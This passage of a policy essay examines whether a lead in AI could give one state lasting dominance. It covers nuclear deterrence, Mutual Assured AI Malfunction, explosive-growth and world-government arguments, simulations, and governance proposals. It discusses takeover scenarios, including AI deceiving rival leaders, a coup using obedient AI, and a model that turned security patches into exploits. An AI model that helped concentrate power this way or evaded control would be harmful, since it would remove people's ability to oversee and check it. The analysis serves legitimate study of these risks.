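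If a balance of power kept small states safe, these years should have been dangerous for them. The United States did overthrow the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, and Fazal counts both invasions as violent state deaths, although the United States did not want either country's territory. But it left in place dozens of other states that it could have overrun.

Distance doesn't explain which countries escaped foreign control. American forces occupied Iraq, on the other side of the world, while a hostile government survived in Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. Nuclear weapons explain a little more, since the United States invaded Iraq, which had none, and negotiated with North Korea, which tested its first in 2006. But only nine states have them. Alliances protected Estonia from Russia, but they were little defence against the United States, which was the strongest ally.

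Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, and nobody could have stopped the Americans from occupying it. They had little reason to try, because they could buy what Costa Ricans produced and an unprovoked conquest would have been unpopular at home, partly because of the norm against conquest. Costa Rica's safety therefore depended largely on the preferences of American leaders and voters, whom Costa Ricans could not replace. Fazal's *State Death* similarly treats the norm as a constraint that the United States imposed and that a change in American power or preferences could erode.

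### Is the norm against conquest weakening?

Researchers disagree about how much the norm against conquest has achieved. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) reports new data showing that attempts to take part of a state remained much more common after 1945 than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, aggressors often started a war and then occupied large areas. Now they more often seize a small area with few people and no garrison, and hope that the owner won't fight for it. Since these small seizures have not become rarer, Altman infers that states are avoiding war rather than obeying a rule about territory.

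A second doubt comes from Douglas Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), which covers the developing world and includes "territorial contenders", groups that hold territory by force whether or not other states recognise them. Lemke finds that contenders became less likely to die after 1945, but he cannot reproduce this result for recognised states once he leaves out the developed world, even though the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. Much of the post-war improvement may have come from rich countries that stopped conquering one another. According to a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Lemke's findings are nevertheless more consistent with a rule-based international society than with realism, the view that power decides such matters.

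Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained the norm against conquest more than anything had in decades. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, described the norm as a crumbling pillar of the international order. By then the American president had also threatened to take over Canada, Greenland and the Panama Canal. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, see such threats as a challenge to a principle that dates from the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy.

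Most borders look safer than these events suggest. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, estimates that 80 percent of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, or 7 percent, have an active dispute in which either state has used or threatened force in the past two decades. New disputes become very rare after twenty years of peace, because trade, policing and daily life adapt to a stable border. Even the Second World War did not reopen disputes over any settled border in Latin America. Schultz worries most about a great power with large territorial ambitions, and about doubts over whether the United States would still help a victim.

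Goettlich expects states to change how they apply the rule more than he expects the rule to disappear. Powerful states might again respect one another's possessions but not apply the rule to weaker countries. They can also do a good deal without breaking the present rule. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to stand trial, but Venezuela's borders did not change. If other countries depended on a state's AI, that state might have even less need of their land.

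### Nuclear weapons as a check on an AI power

A state that cannot match a rival's AI may still be able to destroy the rival's cities with nuclear weapons. If it could do so even after a surprise nuclear attack, it has second-strike capability. States maintain this capability by hiding some of their missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all at once. A state with a secure second strike can refuse a demand that threatens its survival, even if it would lose any war that followed.

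*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others by such means as crippling cyberattacks or advanced drones, but could not escape nuclear retaliation. A "strategic monopoly", which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, would let it escape retaliation as well, so its rivals' fate would depend on its will. AI might create such a monopoly by finding submarines and mobile launchers, improving missile defence, deceiving a rival's leaders about what was happening, or enabling a cyberattack that blocks the order to retaliate.

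The attacker would have to do all this extraordinarily well. Suppose a country has 200 hidden warheads. If the attacker destroys 90 percent of them and shoots down half of those launched in reply, ten still arrive. If it instead destroys 99 percent and shoots down 90 percent of the rest, each warhead has a one in a thousand chance of arriving, and the chance that at least one arrives is still about 18 percent. This assumes that the warheads' fates are independent. If many of them are on the same submarine, the attacker faces a smaller chance of a much larger disaster.

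No attacker could rehearse a disarming strike against a real enemy. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so even better software would need sensors across enormous areas of ocean to find submarines, and the defender could use AI to plan patrols, build decoys and spot intrusions. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued similarly in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. But Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had argued in 2017 that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making arsenals easier to destroy. Those who doubt that AI will undermine deterrence have the better argument when AI only aids present-day forces. Their argument is weaker if a superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years, because nobody knows what such research would find.

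Deterrence can also weaken even if a perfect first strike remains impossible. A government that suspected its submarines were no longer hidden might back down in a crisis or put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. Even a secure arsenal deters only extreme harms. France's nuclear-armed submarines, for example, could not help a mathematician in Lyon get Fable 5 back.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

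Rivals might instead try to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence must expect rivals to sabotage the project, because the state could dominate them if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI.

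The threats escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and could end in wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think states would struggle to protect their projects, because large data centres are easy to find, and building one underground would cost far more than building an ordinary one and could take three to five times as long. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, with no treaty needed.

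This standoff works only if each state knows what its rivals are building and can tell a destabilising project from a data centre that answers customers' questions. The most worrying sign would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They recommend that states agree on steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They also suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a site without revealing its secrets, though they call this speculative. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

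Detecting a recursion may be much harder than they suppose. Missile silos can be recognized by sight, but the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon. Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in a 2025 essay. A rival might miss a sudden advance in software, or attack a harmless project because it misread the evidence. Progress may also be gradual, with no single step that obviously justifies an attack.

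A deeper weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that MAIM gives a nervous government a reason to attack early, before its rival's project is finished. Under mutual assured destruction, a state gains nothing by striking first, because the other side can still retaliate. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned in 2025 that such a doctrine could make the competition less stable. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, is thought to have wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

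Past attacks on nuclear programmes give some guidance on whether states would carry out the threat. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and American aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but none of these targets belonged to a state with nuclear weapons. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attacking a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would mean striking the soil of a nuclear power, and governments have been very reluctant to do anything like that. Covert sabotage is more believable because the victim may not be sure who did it or even that it happened, but sabotage that nobody notices doesn't deter the next attempt.

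MAIM also depends on the nuclear deterrence that AI might weaken. A state can risk sabotaging a stronger rival only if that rival is afraid to respond with overwhelming force, so it has to act while its own arsenal is still secure. A government that waits for clear proof of a recursion may act too late. It seems that MAIM could delay a reckless national AI project and make its leaders more cautious, but that other countries should not rely on it to prevent one.

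Even if MAIM worked perfectly, small countries would depend on one superpower to protect them from the other. Segal describes an AI world dominated by the United States and China, so each government would be the main check on the other's bid for dominance. Neither answers to voters in Nairobi or Lisbon. Each could accept the other's AI as long as it kept its own, much as Britain and France came to accept each other's colonies. Kenyans would then have no vote over either system, and could choose between them only if the superpowers allowed it.

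## How a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

The standoff between the United States and China lasts only while each can hurt the other. One of them might lose that ability without a war, by falling so far behind economically that its rival could ignore it. Tom Davidson explores this route to a decisive strategic advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle very advanced AI. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce over 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the piece speculative and sets aside deterrence and sabotage to focus on the economics.

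### When the larger economy grows faster

In recent history, national economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. American output is about eight times British output, and after a century of equal growth it would still be eight times as large.

Davidson thinks this could change with AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, once robots can do the physical work too. A country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers today, because people take decades to raise and educate. With AGI and robots, it could spend the output on machines that do people's work. Those machines would produce more output, which would pay for more machines, and growth would keep getting faster. His charts use the formula

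Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

As an illustration, suppose two economies start at sizes 60 and 40, and k is 0.001 a year. At first, the larger economy grows 6 percent a year and the smaller one 4 percent.

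| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 8 years and 4 months behind. The delay stays the same, but it matters more and more because the larger economy is growing so quickly by the end.

The formula cannot hold forever, since it makes the larger economy's output infinite after 16 years and 8 months. A real economy would run into physical limits long before then. Davidson's argument only requires growth to speed up until output doubles every couple of years, and to stay that fast for a sustained period. He thinks it plausible that, at the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks.

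### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's first objection to his own argument concerns trade. If countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from everyone else.

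The United States might become dominant if AGI gave it a large enough head start. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share is 25 percent, so it cannot rise eightfold, but Davidson estimates that it would reach about 70 percent if American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

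The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could use this position to bargain for trade on terms that preserved its advantage, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

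The growth example suggests how much withdrawal would slow growth. If the two economies traded so freely that they grew as one economy of 100, their output would double in five years, whereas the larger economy would need more than eight years to double alone. After nine years of joint growth, the next doubling would take six months if they stayed together and ten months for the larger economy alone. This supports Davidson's claim that the sacrifice could be brief, but only once growth is extremely fast. Before that, voters would have to accept years of lower incomes in exchange for a larger share of the world economy.

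### Can the leader keep its technology to itself?

The obstacle to lasting dominance that Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of technology from its leader to others. Others can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved as it used more computing power. Foreign developers can also train their models on the answers of any AI system that a company sells access to.

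Britain's history counts against the comparison with the industrial revolution. Britain restricted the emigration of skilled artisans until 1824 and the export of much textile machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned how the new spinning machines worked, left for America in 1789 and had a cotton mill running in Rhode Island within about two years. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s.

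AGI might spread even more readily, because its owners would have strong reasons to sell it abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to use German factories to build better robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new robots would be too, and each generation would build the next one there. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making very profitable sales, and those companies might lose the business to Chinese competitors.

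One reply is that automated research would leak much less than human research. Few people would know the important secrets, and foreign governments could not place a human spy in a team of AI systems. Copying also takes time. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, a product that took foreign engineers six months to understand would by then be the equivalent of 50 years out of date.

This reply is strong if only one country has advanced AI. If other countries have systems nearly as good, AI can speed up their copying as well. They may also copy less through spying than through sales and publications, which automation does not stop. Which side is right therefore depends largely on how far behind the other countries' AI is, and on whether the leader sells them access to its best systems.

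Davidson's last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure the members of an alliance, and that a single country has less to fear because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. This second answer is less reassuring for citizens than for their government, because they have to trust the government not to leave them behind.

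He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make the effort. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends today's chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian states.

A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would have far more than everyone else. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of the world's output could take more than 60 percent of these resources. Even if it could not, a country that had already reached 90 percent of output could claim 90 percent of the resources, and the others could not undo this later by catching up technologically.

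### From an AGI project to a world government

A country might be able to dominate the world without producing most of its output. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note its author describes as closer to work in progress, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

The argument assumes that developers can make AGI do what they intend. Someone then has to write its basic instructions, settle unclear cases and decide on any changes. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would by default control the behavior of the AGI and the systems it built. This is a more practical form of the extrapolation base problem, since a few officials would decide whose interests a very powerful system served.

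The next premise is that AGI quickly leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Forethought considers some form of explosion fairly likely. If the explosion is large enough, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly stop it. The project might then automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and sabotage any rival attempt to build superintelligence.

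If all this is right, at some point the project would determine what happens next in the world. Its leaders could give power back, for example by publishing their models, but nobody could force them to. The project would count as a government in this sense if Brazil could not arm itself, build its own AI or go into space without the project's permission, even if the project collected no taxes there.

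According to the note, the project's power is uncertain because it would depend on how fast capabilities grew, how long the growth lasted, and how far the project could go without outside help. A very rapid explosion that ended after a modest improvement might leave rivals only slightly behind. If a long explosion depended on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines, other governments could withhold them. Forethought claims only that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

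A project run by a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government can watch it and take it over by force. A government-led project has no such authority above it. Other countries could still threaten to go to war or cut off chipmaking equipment unless they received copies of the models, but these threats would be weaker against a large alliance that included most of the chip supply chain. Forethought bases recommendations for setting up such a project on this analysis.

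The step from superintelligence to dominance is the hardest to assess. Forethought calls the list of things the project might do speculative. Some, such as disarming a nuclear power, would require the project to defeat determined opponents where they are strongest. But only some of these actions would have to succeed for the argument to hold, and past technology is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do.

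### Economists who expect no explosion

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, collects estimates of AI's effects. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American output by between 0.9 and 1.6 percent over ten years. Goldman Sachs estimated that it would raise world output by 7 percent over the same period. The highest ten-year estimate, from a paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, was 45 percent, which would add less than 4 percentage points a year to American growth. Davidson's argument requires output to grow about 40 percent a year.

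The Council of Economic Advisers thinks recent spending already seems to rule out the lowest estimates, because AI investment added to American output at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This is a weak argument against Acemoglu, who was estimating how much the economy would gain from AI over a decade. Building data centres adds to output during construction, even if the machines in them turn out to be only moderately useful.

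Many economists are sceptical of explosive growth because of bottlenecks. Suppose that AI makes half of all work tasks free, but every product still needs people to do the other half. If all workers move to the remaining tasks, output only doubles, however capable the AI is. If just 5 percent of tasks still need people, output can grow twentyfold. Growth can become explosive only if machines can do practically everything, including building more machines.

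The estimates from Acemoglu to Aldasoro all assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. For full replacement, the Council of Economic Advisers cites the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 calculation that growth could reach 45 percent a year, though it leaves AGI largely outside the scope of its paper. So some of the disagreement is about whether AI will soon be able to do nearly all work, and economists have no special expertise on that. They do have good reason to doubt that AI would cause explosive growth if it did only most work.

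### A simulation of lasting leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. It tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it. Some versions of the model also track the gap in capital. These gaps shrink as technology spreads, but they can also reinforce one another, because better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI.

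When there is enough hardware, the lead can grow even without an intelligence explosion if

β × ρ > λx × λz.

Here β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. The two λ terms measure how the leads in technology and use would change on their own, and are negative if the leads would fade. Suppose each lead would fade at 20 percent a year on its own, so the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the gap widens.

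Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the two blocs converged. Between 39 and 62 percent of runs produced a hundredfold income gap by year 20, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. If the blocs start equal, a gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades.

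These figures are shares of simulated runs and do not measure how likely dominance is. They depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the model's inputs. An intelligence explosion, which in the model means that a lead in technology feeds its own growth, was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma drew the number that controls this, λx, evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and any value above zero counts as an explosion. About five-eighths of all runs therefore had one built in. He derived the upper limit by assuming, among other things, that automated research would make software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain as a lasting gap. A sceptic could reasonably set it lower, and far fewer runs would then end in dominance.

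In the simulations, a longer head start made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed the share of runs that converged, so whether a lead lasts depends more on how it compounds than on its initial size. Dominance was also possible without an explosion, mostly when the leader spent its higher income on hardware that the follower could not afford.

The cause also affected whether a late response by the follower could work. Sytsma modeled a follower that waited until the leader's income was five times its own, then tried to restrict the leader's computing power, supply chains and expansion. A medium-strength effort prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the cases without an explosion, but in only 6 percent of those with one. The model leaves out alliances, political responses and the possibility that AGI is unreliable. A large income gap also doesn't necessarily give a country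 the power to command others.

### How large are today's leads?

Measured leads in the quality of AI models are short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI reports that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Its figure for October 2025 was three months. The lag on cybersecurity was longer, at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

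Open models and Chinese models overlap a good deal at the top, though some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some American ones publish theirs. In data from May 2026, Epoch AI scored the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. The difference is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A single figure for the lag can mislead. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says open models are perpetually catching up, but warns that treating the gap as one distance hides which capabilities the models have. Most comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one in-house. A model that lags can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each.

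American advantages in computing power and money look much larger. The United States had about three-quarters of AI computing power in May 2025, although the Council of Economic Advisers notes that the data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. American companies received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies. These figures understate China's effort because they exclude its public spending on AI, which by one estimate was $56 billion in 2025. Spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

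So far, a large American lead in chips and money has produced only a small lead in what the models can do, probably in large part because the technology spreads between countries. American companies publish research and sell access to their models worldwide, and the United States accounts for only 19 percent of ChatGPT's web traffic. Almost all Chinese models are trained on American hardware. The small lead is therefore good evidence that technology spreads quickly while companies are free to sell it, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a national project kept its best models secret and stopped selling chips.

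A short lag could also matter more in future. If AI research ran ten times as fast, a follower that stayed four months behind would lack advances that now take more than three years. On present evidence, no country is close to dominance, and the United States would have to double its share of world output just to meet Davidson's first requirement. But much of that evidence would become irrelevant if an intelligence explosion began in a project that shared nothing with others.

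### What dominance would do to outsiders

If one government became so dominant that all the others together could not stop it, the balance of power would be gone, and with it the main reason for a selfish government to consider foreigners. In 2003, for example, Europe's threat to tax American goods helped end the American steel tariffs. If the rest of the world produced only 7 percent of global output, as the smaller economy does in year 16 of the growth example, few American exporters would notice such a threat.

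The dominant government could then extend its power as far as it chose. It might interfere little, as the United States did with most small countries after 1991. But that restraint was easier because conquest risked American lives and public support. About 4,500 American service members died in Iraq, and the war became deeply unpopular at home. A government with automated soldiers, police and officials could occupy a country without risking its own voters' lives.

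Other states might survive in name. Under British rule, hundreds of Indian princes kept their thrones and ran much of their states' internal affairs, while Britain controlled their foreign relations and could depose them. Fazal counts a state as dead once it has lost control of its foreign policy. A dominant AI power could similarly leave Portugal its parliament, language and school system. Some useful variety would remain, since Portugal could still try a new way of teaching mathematics. But it could not try a different policy on anything the dominant government cared about, such as who may build advanced AI, so nobody could learn how the alternatives compared.

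Emigration would offer little protection from the dominant state, because its rules would also apply in other countries, and other governments could shelter its critics only with its permission. People would gain the most by moving to the dominant country itself, if it let them in and its citizens had votes and a share of its wealth.

Outsiders might still become much richer. Even in the growth example, the smaller economy nearly triples in 16 years. A generous dominant power could also cure diseases everywhere and prevent wars between other states. Many people would accept that arrangement, especially people whose own governments are poor or brutal. But they would have no vote on its terms, and nobody could stop a later government of the dominant power from changing them.

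If an alliance became dominant instead of one country, its members would keep some of these protections against one another. Britain and Japan could bargain with the United States, and people could move between member countries. If Nigeria and Brazil were outside the alliance, their people would be no better protected than if a single country were dominant.

### What it would do to the leader's own citizens

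Citizens of the dominant country would lose much of the protection that the four conditions give them against their own government, even though they would seem to gain the most. Their country would be very rich, and their votes would help choose a government that nobody else could resist.

Rivalry between countries has sometimes helped minorities at home. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to consider school segregation in light of the struggle with the Soviet Union, because racial discrimination helped Communist propaganda. The Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. Black Americans and their lawyers had fought the case for their own reasons, but the rivalry gave the federal government another reason to support them. A government with no rivals would worry less about being seen mistreating a minority.

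Journalists and politicians in danger from a dominant government would also have nowhere to go, because no other state could refuse to hand them over. After Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance programmes in 2013, he could avoid arrest only because Russia, which the United States could not command, let him stay. With AI systems to watch people and enforce the law, a dominant government could also reach further into the lives of those who stayed.

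Elections could still protect citizens if the people in control of the AI obeyed the results, but Davidson's account gives some reason to worry that they might not. Blocking diffusion takes unusual coordination, and he thinks one way the United States might achieve it is through a coup by a small group that uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. Americans would then still live in the dominant country but have no more say in its decisions than Kenyans. Similarly, when the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the Roman Empire in 212, Roman citizens had not chosen their rulers for about two centuries.

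## What could take the place of a lost condition

When a government's decisions begin to affect people who have no vote on them, it can give those people a vote, or it can limit what it does to them and pay for any harm it still causes. Political theorists debated this choice years before anyone applied it to AI.

### Votes or limits

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, favoured giving votes to everyone affected, in principle. He pointed out that who a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can use its actual effects to choose the voters beforehand. The electorate would have to include everyone any decision might affect, which is nearly everybody in the world. Since he thought this impossible in practice, he proposed relying instead on international law, under which countries would compensate the foreigners they harmed.

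Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, added that including people whom a decision does not affect does no harm, because if people vote on their interests, the unaffected will vote at random and make no difference. That holds only for decisions with large margins. If eight billion people voted by tossing coins, one side would typically win by about 70,000 votes. A margin of that size would rarely change a national election, but a village of 1,000 people who all wanted the same thing would get it barely more than half the time.

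Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, would limit what a demos may do to outsiders rather than give them a vote. He compares a demos to a person, who may not injure her neighbours but doesn't have to give them a vote on everything she does. Members of a demos may impose burdens on one another, because those who lose one vote benefit from the system and may win the next. Outsiders have no such prospect, so the demos may not injure them. In *GPTW: Defining the Demos* (2008), his summary of an early version of the paper, he called compensation the ideal, whereas Goodin saw it as an inferior substitute for a say.

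Limits suit harms that are easy to identify. When British sulphur turned Norwegian lakes acid, the Norwegians affected needed lower emissions more than a few votes in British elections. Compensation works badly, though, when the state that did the harm also decides what it owes. In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux, in breach of an 1868 treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $106 million, including interest, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

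Saunders also makes an exception that could matter a great deal for AI, saying that democracy does not require a wider franchise "unless injuries cannot be avoided". If one government's AI could not avoid injuring people abroad, his own argument would support giving them a vote.

Nili, in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, calls the boundary problem "an analytical distraction" in thinking about global reform. On this view, the case for reform rests on justice. If a Kenyan clinic loses its software because of an order from Washington, its complaint is about how Washington treated it, and that complaint would be just as strong if philosophers had already settled who belongs to which demos.

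Nili is probably right about what justifies reform, but anyone who designs a reform faces the boundary problem again. A shared institution needs members and voting shares, and a general commitment to justice won't settle whether Japan should have 2 percent of the votes or 5 percent.

### Guarantees for those left out

The least demanding proposal is that whoever leads in AI should promise to respect other countries' independence and share the proceeds with them. Forethought argues that the first AGI project might become a world government, and therefore recommends such a promise, partly for the leader's safety. Countries that expect to lose their independence might steal models, cut corners on safety or attack data centres.

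Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty under which an outside country would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without permission, and had not attacked a member. It would then receive part of the project's profits, access to some of its models and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would also commit not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

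Forethought reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, half in equal national shares and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Kenya, with 0.7 percent of the world's people, would get about 0.06 percent of the equity. If the project made a profit of $10 trillion a year, Kenya would receive about $6 billion, or a little over $100 per person. The American share per person would be roughly 140 times as large. The money would help Kenyans, but it would give them little influence over the project.

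The guarantee is meant to restore limited reach, and the leader can offer it without persuading anyone else. But it protects only sovereignty, and Washington did not send anyone into France or overrule a French law when it cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. To help the mathematician in Lyon, the guarantee would have to promise continued supply, which is a larger concession. Countries in good standing would also have given up training the most advanced models themselves, so they would have no equivalent if the project changed its terms.

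### A project that several democracies own

Forethought would rather have several governments own the project from the start. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would pay for the project, hire one or more companies to build AGI, and stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Forethought admits that this group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but doubts that anything broader is feasible.

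Votes would follow equity, and each country's weight would be fixed. Forethought rejects one person, one vote because, after AGI, a country might increase its population very quickly with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. The fastest-growing country could then take control. One vote per country would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. Fixed weights avoid both problems, though they could become badly out of date as populations changed.

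The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes.

This threshold restrains the United States less than it seems to. Companies could not vote with the shares they bought. If the founders held all the voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 percent, and would pass the two-thirds mark alone. It would fall below that mark only if other countries held more than 26 votes. The real restraint is another rule in Forethought's proposal, which requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule, so anyone who used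 that text would need to add it.

The project's structure would end five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, and the members would then negotiate a permanent one. Forethought takes this idea from Intelsat, the consortium that built a global network of communications satellites. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that Intelsat's members voted roughly in proportion to what they invested and used, and that the United States dominated at first but others gradually gained power. The United States had about 61 percent of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964, but the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited each member to 40 percent.

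Intelsat is a good precedent for drafting the agreement but a weaker one for the politics. The United States needed the other members because a satellite call from New York to Paris requires a ground station in France. It would need foreign partners for AGI too, at least while it relied on Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips. But five years after AGI it might be able to make its own, and its partners would have much less to withhold in a renegotiation, so an agreement that expired before AGI would suit them better. Intelsat also failed to prevent the Soviet Union and its allies from setting up a competing network, Intersputnik. A similar split over AGI would be far more dangerous.

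If the project worked, it would restore a balance of power inside the leading group. The American government would have to agree, and Forethought gives reasons for it to do so, including shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. America's allies could also threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China. But the American government would have less reason to accept terms that gave its allies enough power to stop it.

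### Shares for anyone who can pay

Bostrom would leave AGI with companies and let people everywhere buy shares in them. In one version, a single publicly traded American company leads the field. Foreign governments, including rivals, may invest up to some limit, such as 20 percent for any one country, and the US government commits not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company would still have to obey American safety laws. Bostrom calls this open global investment, and says the situation in 2025 was already fairly close to it, since anyone could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

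He argues that this would be more representative than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans controlled a national project in equal shares and nobody else had any control, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

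This comparison leaves out who would gain and who would lose. An American without savings would have an equal vote in the ideal national project but no shares in the company, while a rich investor in Singapore would have shares but no vote. A poor farmer in Malawi would have neither, unless her government or a charity bought shares for her, as Bostrom suggests.

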